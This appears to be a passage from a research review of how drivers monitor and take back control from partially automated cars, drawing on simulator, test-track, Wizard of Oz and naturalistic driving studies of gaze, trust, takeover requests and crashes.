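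Crash outcome is also an imperfect measure of how well drivers responded. In 13 of the 150 braking events, the steering wheel was off-centre when the driver switched off the automation, and the car drifted into the next lane without any clear steering from the driver. In 11 others, drivers braked so hard that the simulated car skidded and would not steer. *Coming Back into the Loop* excluded these cases and two more, but the gaze comparison counted every driver, so it included some who avoided a crash by luck and others who may have crashed because of the simulator.

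The order of the drives may matter most. *Coming Back into the Loop* reports that three-quarters of the crashes involved people who did the automated drive first and so had not yet encountered the braking car. Crashes fell from 19 at the first braking event to 4 at the second, which shows how much that experience helped. A driver who had seen the car brake before would have good reason to look straight at it when the alert sounded and to be ready to change lanes. Early gaze on the road and a narrow escape could then both come from knowing what was about to happen, without one causing the other. Louw and colleagues did not report the gaze comparison separately for the two orders.

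Fog is an unusual way to block a driver's view. Louw and colleagues chose it so that drivers' heads and hands would stay in roughly the same place and nobody would need to put anything down. The drivers knew that they could not see, and the road coming back into view was a signal. Someone absorbed in a message gets no such signal and may not realise how much they have missed. Louw and Merat therefore believe that fog underestimates the effect of real disengagement. Louw argues in the thesis that losing information has a similar effect whether or not the driver chose to lose it.

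The bias may run in both directions. People using a phone usually glance up now and then and see some movement at the edge of their vision, and few would go 100 seconds without any view of the road. Heavy fog probably leaves drivers less informed than most phone users, but also more ready to look up.

### The advice to give six seconds

Louw and colleagues recommend that an automated car direct the driver's attention to the cause of a problem at least 6 seconds before a crash would occur. They call this a conservative estimate and expect the figure to rise in more complex traffic.

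Drivers in the experiment had 3 seconds from the alert until the car ahead braked, and 3 more until impact. No other interval was tested, so the results cannot show the minimum safe time. A quarter of the drivers crashed the first time, which suggests that 6 seconds is not enough for people who have never met the situation before. One in nineteen crashed the second time, with the same 6 seconds.

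The advice to direct attention has somewhat better support than the number. The flashing symbol indicated that the car was uncertain but not why, and it was on the dashboard, away from the hazard. Given the early gaze gap, it is a reasonable guess that an alert pointing to the car ahead might have led more drivers to look at it in the first two seconds, but no group received such an alert. The Leeds papers also leave open where to put one. Louw and Merat favour information near the road centre, like a head-up display, while Louw's thesis also suggests avoiding head-up displays in Level 2 cars because they could block the driver's view.

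At 70 mph, a car travels about 190 metres in 6 seconds. A system with a good map could give 6 seconds' notice of a lane that ends or a junction it cannot handle, but rarely of a car that brakes suddenly. The alert in the experiment came before the braking only because the researchers had scripted both.

A system that warned of every car that might brake would raise many false alarms. Four of the six alerts at Leeds preceded harmless events, and Louw and colleagues found that drivers left the automation on in about three-quarters of those events. On a real motorway the proportion of false alarms would be far higher, and drivers might well stop looking up when alerted.

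When automation fails silently, what the driver was doing beforehand does seem to matter. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) replaced the fog with a real visual task on a touchscreen and let the automation fail without a takeover request. The only cues were a dashboard symbol and a tiny sideways movement of the car. The 30 drivers knew that failures would happen and eventually noticed all of them. But they took longer to take over, and left their lane more often, when they had been doing the touchscreen task than when they had only been watching the road and reading signs.

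That experiment had no car to hit. Schwarz and Gaspar's *Silent failure detection in partial automation as a function of visual attentiveness* did include a hazard, and the three drivers who took longest to look back at the road all hit it before they could take back control.

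## The Volvo test-track experiments: crashing with eyes on the road

Much of the research on supervising automation assumes that a driver who sees a hazard will act on it. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption at Volvo Cars in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. In their experiments, 106 people rode in real cars that drove almost flawlessly for half an hour before an obstacle appeared in the lane. For 76 of them, the car did nothing to avoid it, and 21 of those drivers crashed. Fifteen of the 21 had not looked away from the road in the last five seconds.

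### Half an hour of near-perfect driving

The participants were all Volvo employees, but none worked on developing automation. Each sat at the wheel of an XC90 on AstaZero, a test track near Gothenburg, while the car followed a robot-controlled XC90 along a rural road at up to 70 km/h. There was no other traffic, and a safety driver and a test leader rode along. The researchers told the participants to supervise the car at all times and explained that they could steer or brake whenever they wanted.

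After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved around an object, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later timed the sequence from video in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). Drivers could first see the object from a crest in the road, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. Three seconds later, the car ahead hid it again. That car began to swerve when drivers were 3.5 seconds from the object, and the object was in full view with 2.5 seconds left.

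At 70 km/h, a car covers about 49 metres in 2.5 seconds and needs about 24 metres to stop under hard braking (8 m/s²). A driver who waited for a full view therefore had about 1.3 seconds to start braking. Steering could begin slightly later, and every driver who avoided the object had started steering by the time it was one second away.

In the first of the three experiments, the researchers told 30 drivers that their "self-driving car" was designed to manage the whole route but that they should still supervise it. The drivers received no reminders to pay attention. All 30 looked away from the road for more than 2 seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than 8 seconds, counting closed eyes as looking away. The longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds, during which the driver looked at the centre of the steering wheel. Another driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Nobody could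 crash, because the car braked by itself 2 seconds before it would have hit the obstacle.

In the second and third experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The 16 drivers in the second read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility. Most of the 60 drivers in the third attended a half-hour class one day to two weeks before the experiment, and the rest had the same training on the day. All 60 watched videos of risky situations and were told explicitly that the car would not detect objects on the road.

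All 76 drivers received reminders if they looked away for too long. Half of the drivers in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and received a reminder if they took them off for 5 seconds. A test leader in the back seat watched the driver on video and triggered the reminders manually.

| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
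| Class | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 |
| All drivers | | | 21 of 76 |

Any contact with the object counted as a crash. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

### What reminders and training achieved

The reminders seem to have made drivers less likely to look away from the road for long. For a typical driver, 11.3% of glances away from the road lasted longer than 2 seconds in the first experiment, compared with 7.0% in the second. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than 8 seconds at a time.

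But drivers with reminders looked away more often, about 664 times an hour against 566, and the share of time they spent looking at the road was only slightly higher, at 81.6% against 78.8%. Victor and colleagues call this share "percent road centre", but they hand-coded it to include any glance along the car's path, so it is not comparable with the Leeds figures, which are based on a 6-degree circle. The drivers in the second experiment also had the manual and a new dashboard display, so the reminders may not fully explain the shorter glances.

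More training made no detectable difference to crashes. The crash rate was 31% among drivers who had only read the manual and 27% among those who had taken the class. Every group that faced an obstacle the car did not avoid had received some instructions, so the experiments cannot show how many crashes the instructions prevented. The first experiment doesn't settle this either, because its cars braked automatically at an earlier point than most drivers in the third experiment began to steer.

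Experiencing an earlier failure did not reliably protect drivers. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted slowly into the lane to its left, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag. At Leeds, by contrast, far fewer drivers crashed the second time the car ahead braked. The Volvo drivers faced two different problems, and some may have wrongly learned from the first that they could wait for the car to correct itself, because it eventually steered back if they did not.

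### Where the drivers who crashed were looking

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds. In the second experiment, the five drivers who crashed looked at the road for 84% of the time between 15 and 10 seconds before impact, 97% of the next five seconds and 100% of the last five.

The results of the third experiment are less clear. Six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with only 3 of the 44 who avoided the obstacle, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.008). A driver who checked the dashboard just as the car ahead began to swerve could still have watched the obstacle for the final 2 seconds, but would have had less time to work out what was happening. Looking away may therefore have contributed to some crashes, though it cannot explain the other 15.

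Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the object before the car ahead swerved, although their eyes had been on the road when it first came into view. Some may have looked straight at it without registering it. The object was also about 200 metres away at that point, and drivers who avoided it may have missed it at that distance too.

### Expecting the car to act

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes mainly to a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it could do. By the time a driver sees an object in the lane, the car has kept its lane and its distance for half an hour. The driver therefore expects it to brake or steer around the object as well, and does not act as the object gets closer. Some drivers realise too late that the car is not going to react, and others never realise it.

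Interviews with the drivers fit this account. One said, "I thought that the car would brake or stop, thus I did not act." Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene.

The timing of drivers' responses is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on their explanations. Drivers rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who gave high ratings, while the other 30 gave low or middling ones. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers with high and low trust first showed visible surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But after noticing that something was unusual, the high-trust drivers took longer to steer, starting a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers.

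Drivers also showed surprise about 2 seconds earlier when the obstacle was the inflatable car than when it was the smaller bag. Yet in the third experiment, 8 of 30 drivers hit the car and 8 of 30 hit the bag, which suggests that slow detection was not the main problem.

Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked.

The trust ratings are less convincing because drivers gave them after the event. Drivers who had just hit a garbage bag without doing anything had an obvious reason to say that they trusted the car, just as those who had intervened to avoid a crash had an obvious reason to say that they did not. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the ratings show an association but cannot establish that trust caused the crashes.

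High trust also doesn't explain why 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who did not, although the difference (p = 0.028) missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 used to allow for multiple tests. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the drivers who crashed were watching the scene in a general way but had stopped predicting how quickly the vehicle ahead should grow or shrink in their view. They would have to start predicting this again before realising that something was wrong. If this explanation is right, the most dangerous combination is strong trust and shallow monitoring, and a camera-based system could wrongly classify shallow monitoring as attention.

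### How this differs from distraction

The drivers in these crashes mostly had the information that a distracted driver would get by looking up, but they were wrong about who would act on it. Victor and colleagues compare this to two players who each leave a ball for the other, so that it drops between them even though both can see it.

An alert to watch the road makes sense for a distracted driver, but it does not help one who is already watching the road. A warning that the car has not detected the object would be more relevant. The car usually cannot give this warning, because it would first have to detect the object, and then it could brake instead.

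A steady gaze ahead is therefore weak evidence that a driver will step in. A monitoring system that checked only whether drivers faced the road would have given 15 of the 21 who crashed a perfect score for the last five seconds. The Leeds drivers who stared at the braking car and then hit it would have scored almost as well. Monitoring, as Merat and colleagues use the term, includes understanding what the automation is doing, which these drivers misunderstood.

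### Do hands on the wheel matter?

Many carmakers use hands on the wheel as a second sign that the driver is engaged. This sign seemed excellent in the second Volvo experiment, where all 11 drivers who avoided the bag took hold of the wheel in the last five seconds, and none of the five who crashed touched it in the last 15.

Those drivers could choose whether to hold the wheel, so the ones who did had probably already decided they might need to act. In the third experiment, requiring everyone to hold the wheel did not lead them to the same decision. Nine of 30 drivers crashed with the requirement, compared with 7 of 30 without it. Of the nine who crashed, seven already had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision.

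Drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel did not steer earlier either. Pipkorn and colleagues found that they began to steer a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without the requirement. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). Drivers take much less time to move their hands to the wheel than to decide to steer.

With groups of 30, the experiment could not rule out a useful benefit from a hands-on rule. The crash figures are compatible with a true effect from about 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more. The experiment also tested only obstacles straight ahead, not cases where the car suddenly steers the wrong way and a driver holding the wheel may resist the movement by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers responded better to a lane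 drift when the car made them hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look up. A hands-on rule may also discourage people from picking up a phone, but the Volvo experiment did not test this.

### Picking out likely crashers earlier in the drive

Gaze during the last few seconds separated the two groups poorly, but gaze over the previous half hour did better. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined complete drives by 54 of the participants and found three patterns that went with a higher risk of crashing:

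- little visual attention to the road ahead
- gaze concentrated unusually tightly on the road centre
- slow visual responses to attention reminders

Pipkorn and colleagues found low attention most often, in 70% of the drivers who crashed. Shortly before the obstacle came into view, about 70% of the drivers who later crashed were looking at the road, compared with about 86% of the others. Once it had appeared, the two groups looked at the road about equally. So the drivers who crashed with their eyes on the road had often spent less of the drive looking at it. Perhaps they trusted the car, and so looked away during the drive and later waited for the car to act.

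In the second pattern, the driver's eyes hardly leave the road centre, which may mean the driver is staring rather than checking mirrors and verges. A monitoring system that sets only a minimum for percent road centre would flag drivers who show the first pattern but pass those who show the second, so it would also need a maximum.

Slow responses to reminders may be the most informative of the three, because they show how a driver treats a direct request to supervise. But they can be measured only in drivers who look away long enough to trigger a reminder. Trust ratings could not have served as an early warning, because the rating that sharply separated the groups came after the crash.

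Tivesten and colleagues combined measures of all three patterns in an algorithm that could run in real time in any car with an eye tracker. In their abstract, they describe its performance in classifying crashers as "very high" but give no hit rate (the share of crashers it caught) or false-alarm rate (the share of other drivers it wrongly flagged). They developed the algorithm using at most 21 crashes. With so few, a handful of unusual drivers can determine where the thresholds fall, and such an algorithm usually performs worse on new people.

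False alarms would also be a bigger problem on ordinary roads. Suppose an algorithm caught 90% of the drivers who would crash and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. On the test track, where 28% crashed, nearly four in five flagged drivers would be ones who would crash. If only 2% of drivers on a real motorway would fail to respond to an obstacle, about one in six flagged drivers would be correctly identified. That might be acceptable if the car only displayed a reminder. But Tivesten and colleagues also suggest reducing the system's performance or switching it off, which would annoy the drivers who were wrongly flagged.

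### How far the results carry

The 28% crash rate is for a driver's first encounter with an obstacle after a long period of nearly perfect automation. Each driver faced only one obstacle, so nobody knows how many would have crashed at a second. The experiments also cannot show how many of the 21 crashes were due to automation, because no group drove manually, and some attentive drivers might hit an object that appears from behind a swerving car even when they are steering.

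The car's reliability also matters. Drivers of a Level 2 car that wanders in its lane or brakes at odd moments get regular reminders that they may have to intervene. Pipkorn and colleagues expect such drivers to trust the system less and steer more often. The Volvo results may therefore apply better to a very good system than to a mediocre one, and improving the automation could make the remaining failures harder for drivers to catch.

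The test track probably inflated the number of crashes. Drivers knew they were in a study run by their own employer, that other people were in the car, and that the obstacle was soft. Some said afterwards that hitting it would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. On a public road, a driver would risk much more by waiting to see what happened.

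Drivers of other cars have also waited. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested 96 people in an Infiniti with Level 2 automation on a Virginia test track. For some, a vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal a slower one. Several attentive drivers did not brake, and said they wanted to "see what the car would do". Their adaptive cruise control could slow the car for the vehicle ahead, so waiting was less clearly a mistake than in the Volvo experiments. But a driver who learns that waiting works in this situation may also wait for the car to respond to an object it cannot detect.

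A BMW study provides contrary evidence. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues had 20 people drive hands-free on highways in Phoenix, Arizona, while a safety driver secretly made the car drift towards the shoulder, once with a warning and once without. All the drivers controlled both drifts. In the 18 cases with usable video, they responded within 1.5 seconds. Some said afterwards that the system, not the driver, was responsible for driving, but they grabbed the wheel as quickly as the others.

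So a mistaken belief about responsibility does not always stop people from acting. The type of failure may explain the difference. Drivers can see that something is wrong when a car leaves its lane at 65 mph, but a car approaching an obstacle behaves the same way whether it is about to brake or has detected nothing, and the driver finds out which only when it is nearly too late. The BMW drivers also had real traffic and concrete barriers to worry about, and the safety driver triggered a drift only when those drivers were paying attention.

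A clear request to take over removes the doubt about who should act. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) compared the Volvo crashes with a second test-track experiment, in which the car did not need supervision and issued a takeover request shortly before a hazard came into view. Every driver took over, none collided, and they responded much as they did when they had been driving manually. However, the automated drives lasted no more than about 15 minutes, and a Level 2 car cannot issue such a request for an obstacle it has not detected.

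## Where drivers look when the car hands back control on real roads

In two studies on public roads, one in Sweden and one in Massachusetts, drivers tended to look at the dashboard first after a takeover request. Both groups looked at the road less just after the request than just before it, although the Swedish drivers had been free to read or use a phone until then and the American drivers were supposed to have been watching the road.

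### A car with a secret driver

In a Wizard of Oz study, someone secretly operates a machine that participants believe is working by itself, which lets researchers study automation that nobody sells yet. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) used this method in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, with 30 Volvo employees in ordinary traffic on a ring road in Gothenburg.

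The researchers' car had a second steering wheel and set of pedals in the middle of the back seat, hidden from participants. Participants could see the head and shoulders of the person sitting there, so the researchers described this person as a safety driver who would step in only if necessary. In fact, this person did all the "automated" driving.

With this method, researchers can study drivers in real traffic and real motion without a working automated car. But drivers who believe a safety driver is supervising the automation have good reason to relax, and Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lengthened some looks away from the road.

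Each participant drove two laps of about 30 km, with speed limits of 70 or 80 km/h and a test leader in the car. The automation drove for four stretches of four to six minutes, each ending with a takeover request. Participants knew they were not responsible for the driving during these stretches, and they could bring a phone, a magazine or anything else to pass the time. Pipkorn and colleagues describe the system as roughly Level 4, but the driver's duty resembled that of a Level 3 driver.

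The request was a tone and the message "Autopilot ending" in the instrument cluster, the display directly in front of the driver. A red bar on the display shrank over the 6 seconds that drivers had to respond. To switch off the automation, they held down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds while two turquoise bars on the display moved together. A voice then said, "Drive the car."

### Gaze before the request

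The researchers labelled each driver's gaze by hand, at ten samples per second, from 30 seconds before each request to 30 seconds after it. They compared it with the participants' gaze when driving manually and alone on the same stretches of road. As in the earlier Volvo experiments, percent road centre here includes any look at the road ahead.

During automation, the median driver looked at the road 41.2% of the time, compared with 75.4% in manual driving. When drivers looked away, they mostly looked at a phone or another item they were using. Drivers varied widely, and some watched the road for most of the automated stretches.

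The length of individual off-road glances changed even more than the total. In manual driving, 2% of off-road glances lasted longer than 2 seconds, and the longest lasted 3.6 seconds. During automation, 38% lasted longer than 2 seconds and 7% longer than 20 seconds. One lasted about five minutes, almost the whole automated stretch.

Pipkorn and colleagues compare these results with a 2012 simulator experiment by Merat, Jamson and colleagues, in which drivers who were also free to do other things looked at the road centre 54% of the time. Drivers looked at the road centre less on the real road, which is some evidence against the idea that people look away a lot in simulators only because they can't get hurt. The comparison is imperfect because the Gothenburg drivers thought they had a safety driver and the two studies may have defined the road centre differently.

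### Fifteen seconds to get back to normal

When the takeover request came, drivers were looking at the road in 37% of cases, at a phone or another secondary task in 34%, and at the centre screen area in 11%. One second later, they were looking at the road in only 8% of cases.

Phone use cannot explain the drop in the share of drivers looking at the road during the first second after the tone. More than three-quarters of the drivers who were watching the road when the tone sounded must have looked away within that second, even if everyone looking at the road at the end of it had also been looking there at the start. Many of them looked at the instrument cluster to find out what the tone meant. After 75% of the requests, drivers glanced at the cluster at least twice in the first 6 seconds.

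Over those 6 seconds, drivers looked at the road a median of 34% of the time, less than during automation. The share then rose as they looked at the cluster less often. Between 15 and 30 seconds after the request, it was 71.3%, almost the same as the 71.4% in a matching stretch of manual driving.

The 15-second figure is approximate. Pipkorn and colleagues chose the boundary by looking at a chart of all the drivers' gaze, not by averaging individual recovery times, so some drivers may have recovered much sooner. The statistics for the final comparison are also inconsistent. The paper gives a p-value of 0.79, but its test statistic (z = −2.67) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008, which would be a significant difference. The decimal point was probably misplaced, since the two medians are nearly identical and z = −0.267 gives a p-value of 0.79.

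Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) analysed the same 30 people again in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* and found that everyone switched off the automation within 10 seconds. After 72% of requests, the driver first looked at the instrument cluster, before taking the wheel or moving a foot to the accelerator. Pipkorn's thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), reports that in about 5% of cases drivers switched off the automation without having looked at the road at all, while the car was travelling at up to 80 km/h.

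According to the thesis, drivers who were looking at a phone or similar item when the request tone sounded were generally slower at every step than drivers who were looking at the road. Where drivers were looking was more strongly associated with their response than the number of requests they had already received.

Practice made no clear difference to gaze either. Drivers watched the road about the same amount in the 6 seconds after each of the four requests, although an hour of driving is a short time to change a habit. The physical part of taking over may be easier to learn. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023), a Wizard of Oz study of 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic near San Francisco, found that transitions became faster with experience. The Gothenburg drivers had less left to learn because they had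 practised switching the automation on and off, while the San Francisco drivers had no training beforehand.

### When Super Cruise stops steering

Super Cruise is a Level 2 system from General Motors that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways. A camera tracks the driver's head position and triggers increasingly insistent alerts if the driver seems not to be watching the road. *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023) studied 14 people from the Boston area who each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month. After about an hour and a half of training, they could use the car as they liked, and it recorded them throughout.

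The drivers covered 5,514 miles with the system on. It disengaged by itself 265 times, or about once every 21 miles, for reasons including roadworks, system faults and drivers accelerating too hard. Individual drivers experienced between 0 and 52 disengagements. The researchers analysed the 187 disengagements in which they could see the driver's eyes and hands and the system had been on for at least 10 seconds.

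Most of these handovers were gentle. In 89% of them, the car returned steering to the driver but kept controlling its speed, and it continued to help with lane centring until the driver actively steered. Three-quarters of all disengagements happened in daylight, and nine-tenths on dry roads.

Drivers looked at the road 83% of the time in the 5 seconds before a disengagement and 68% of the time in the 5 seconds after it. The share of time they spent looking at the instrument cluster rose from 8% to 27%. These figures come from *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, the conference version of the study by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer.

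Drivers moved their eyes between the road and the cluster more than twice as often after a disengagement as before it. Across all 187 events, the researchers counted 418 of these movements, in either direction, in the 10 seconds before a disengagement and 915 in the 10 seconds after. Individual looks at the cluster stayed short, averaging 0.71 seconds before and 0.84 seconds after.

Long glances at the road largely disappeared after a disengagement. Gershon and colleagues estimated that the 85th-percentile road glance fell from 6.63 seconds before to 1.77 seconds after. The typical road glance shortened much less, from 2.02 to 1.45 seconds, and that difference was not statistically significant.

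Drivers had been driving hands-free 78% of the time, but most had at least one hand on the wheel about 1.5 seconds after the alert. Those who started with no hands on the wheel took an average of 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those who already had a hand there. At 65 mph, the car travels about 17 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. The extra distance probably added little danger, because Super Cruise was still helping with the steering.

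As in the second Volvo experiment, drivers chose whether to hold the wheel, so holding it may not explain the difference. Some may have taken hold because they had seen traffic cones ahead and expected the system to disengage.

### Hands back before eyes

| | Gothenburg | Boston area |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 14 |
| Driver's duty before the alert | Be ready to respond to a request | Watch the road throughout |
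| Alerts analysed | 112 | 187 |
| Gaze on the road before the alert | 41% (over 30 s) | 83% (over 5 s) |
| Gaze on the road after the alert | 34% (over 6 s) | 68% (over 5 s) |
| Return of gaze to the road | Manual level after about 15 s | Recovery starts after 6.1 s |

The recovery times in the last row measure different things. Pipkorn and colleagues compared gaze with manual driving, while Gershon and colleagues looked for when the share of gaze on the road began to rise again. That share was still below its earlier level when their recordings ended at 10 seconds, and they had no manual driving for comparison.

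In both studies, though, drivers took back control before they were watching the road normally again. The Super Cruise drivers had been steering for roughly four seconds before their gaze began to recover. Pipkorn reports that drivers in the Gothenburg study and two related test-track experiments took an average of 2.9 to 4.1 seconds to switch off the automation, so the Gothenburg drivers typically switched it off in the middle of the period when they were looking at the road least. A study that measured only takeover time, which averaged 2.7 seconds across 129 earlier experiments, would have counted these takeovers as prompt and successful.

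The most likely cause is the alert itself. It signals that something has changed, and drivers have to look at a display below the road for the details. In Boston, looks down at the lap or centre screen fell from 5% to 2% of the time, but drivers still watched the road less because they were looking at the instrument cluster more.

What drivers were doing before a request to take over seems to determine how much they were watching the road before their gaze dropped. In another simulator study, published by Merat, Jamson and colleagues in 2014, some drivers had to keep looking ahead during automation and received requests at fixed intervals. About 5 seconds after a request, they were looking at the road around 70% of the time, which is close to the Super Cruise figure and about twice the Gothenburg one. So an alert may briefly distract almost anyone, but a driver who has been on a phone also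 has to put it down and check the traffic.

Neither road study compared display designs, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from these particular displays. The Gothenburg request seems likely to hold drivers' gaze, because it showed a countdown and then two bars indicating whether the driver had held the buttons long enough. In Boston, the researchers counted looks at the steering wheel as looks at the cluster, so some drivers may just have been glancing at the wheel as they reached for it. Others may have been checking whether they could switch Super Cruise on again, which they were free to do.

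The explanation also covers only takeovers that begin with an alert, but drivers often act first. Wang and Zhou (2026) analysed driving logs in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* and found that in about two-thirds of takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to act before the system disengaged.

### Is it bad to check the display?

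Super Cruise drivers have a good reason to look at the instrument cluster when the system disengages. After most disengagements the car still controlled its speed, but after about one in nine it controlled neither speed nor steering. A driver who wrongly assumes the car is still controlling its speed may wait for it to brake, much like the Volvo drivers who watched as their cars hit a garbage bag. Good monitoring includes knowing what the automation is doing, but percent road centre counts a glance at the cluster to find out as inattention.

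The Gothenburg drivers had less to find out, because the automation was going to hand back all of the driving. They needed to know only that it was ending and how to switch it off. A spoken message could have told them both while they watched the road, but looking down for a few seconds was acceptable because the car was responsible for the driving until they pressed the buttons. Super Cruise drivers were responsible the whole time, so every look at the cluster took time away from supervising. At 65 mph, a car travels about 24 metres during these drivers' average look at the cluster.

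Neither study tested how drivers coped with a hazard just after an alert, so neither can show whether those looks did any harm. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) did include a hazard in their test-track experiment, *It's about time!*. They used the same swerving car and hidden obstacle as the Volvo crash experiments, but this time the automation issued a takeover request 18 or 9 seconds before the car would have hit the obstacle, which was about 15 or 6 seconds before the car ahead began to swerve. In both conditions, drivers took about the same time to look at the display and then at the road, and nobody crashed. With the earlier request, drivers generally started to brake sooner, even before the obstacle was visible.

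So checking the display seems harmless when the hazard is at least 6 seconds away. In the thesis, these drivers also did about as well as a comparison group using only adaptive cruise control, who received no takeover request. Rydström and colleagues similarly found that automation barely affected how people drove after taking over, although they studied congested traffic without staged emergencies.

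The Leeds fog experiments are more worrying, because the car ahead braked only 3 seconds after the alert. If the drivers who crashed spent the first 2 seconds looking at the flashing symbol on the dashboard, the alert may have contributed to the crashes it was meant to prevent. The researchers did not test this, though they could have done so by giving some drivers the same warning by voice alone.

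Pipkorn and colleagues suggest putting the takeover request on a head-up display, which projects information onto the windscreen, so drivers do not have to look down. They add that a driver facing the road may still be reading the message. A camera-based monitoring system would then probably classify the driver as attentive.

The thesis also makes a stricter proposal, that the driver monitoring system should stop drivers from switching off the automation until they have looked at the road. This would address the 5% of cases in which drivers took over without looking, but a driver wearing sunglasses, or one whose eyes the camera had lost, might be unable to take control when they needed to. Delaying the handover is safe only if the automation can keep driving in the meantime, which a Level 2 system may not do.

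### Missing data from Level 3 cars on sale

The Gothenburg drivers stood in for Level 3 users, but they were not typical, because they worked for a carmaker and tried the system on a single day. If they had used it for weeks and come to trust it more, they might have watched the road even less, or they might have learned what the tone meant and stopped checking the display. Pipkorn and colleagues call for a longer study in everyday driving.

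No such study of gaze in production Level 3 cars seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work is another Wizard of Oz experiment, described in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues. Eight Dutch driving assessors experienced a simulated Level 3 system in real traffic jams. They sat in the back behind a partition, with a dummy steering wheel and a live video view of the road, and said aloud what they were thinking.

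The assessors reported that they kept watching the traffic while the system was on and wanted to understand what it was doing. Together they received 88 takeover alerts, and they took over another 43 times without one. This is only weak evidence that Level 3 drivers are more watchful than the Gothenburg results imply, because the researchers had asked the assessors to monitor the system, and the assessors judge other people's driving for a living. The analysis also relied on their accounts rather than recordings of their gaze.

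One reason for the gap may be that few people have had a Level 3 car to drive, and those cars worked only in limited conditions. Even the Mercedes system, approved in Germany for higher speeds than BMW's, was limited to 95 km/h, according to heise online. More cars may follow. Volkswagen has begun testing a Level 3 system in Hefei, China, and aims for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ and then extend it to its large petrol SUVs and pickups (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

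## Naturalistic crash records: when a glance away becomes a collision

Researchers choose when the hazard appears in simulator and test-track studies, so these studies cannot show how often a glance away coincides with a hazard on an ordinary road. Naturalistic studies record people's everyday driving for months or years, and a few of those people crash. The most informative crash records come from manual driving, and they help explain why most glances away do no harm.

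### Rear-end crashes in manual driving

SHRP 2, an American research programme, recorded over a million hours of video of more than 3,000 volunteers driving in six states. In *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data*, a report for the National Academies, Victor, Dozza and colleagues (2015) compared rear-end crashes and near crashes from these recordings with uneventful stretches of driving by the same people. Only 20% to 30% of the data file was complete when they requested their sample, which included about 45 crashes.

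Gaze mattered most between 3 seconds and 1 second before the crash, or before the closest approach in a near crash. Drivers who looked away for those two seconds had 5.9 times the odds of a crash or near crash, compared with drivers who looked ahead. Looking away earlier was also associated with higher risk, but the association was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for those two seconds.

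According to the National Academies report, only four of the drivers who crashed (9%) had looked ahead for the full 12 seconds beforehand, but drivers did so in just 12% of the uneventful stretches too. Drivers usually look away at some point in 12 seconds, and those who crashed tended to do it at the wrong moment.

In the typical crash, the driver looked away while nothing was happening, the vehicle ahead then began to slow, and the driver looked back too late. Often a queue was forming further ahead, hidden behind that vehicle. In a second group of crashes, the driver looked away when the gap was already closing, often because poor visibility made this hard to notice. Most drivers avoided looking away while they were closing on the vehicle ahead, so they were already choosing when to look away based on what they expected to happen, but their expectations were sometimes wrong.

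Most of the crashes involved glances shorter than 2 seconds, because short glances are much more common than long ones. A rule against glances over 2 seconds, like the one in NHTSA's distraction guidelines, would therefore not address most of these crashes, although longer average glances were associated with higher risk.

Gaze measures predicted crashes and near crashes better than the type of secondary task did. Texting multiplied the odds of these events by 5.6 and talking on a phone cut them to about a tenth, but looking away around the time the vehicle ahead braked did not fully account for either effect. The sample covers only rear-end events, and its crashes were mostly minor, so it may not represent fatal motorway crashes.

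### Looming and a worked example

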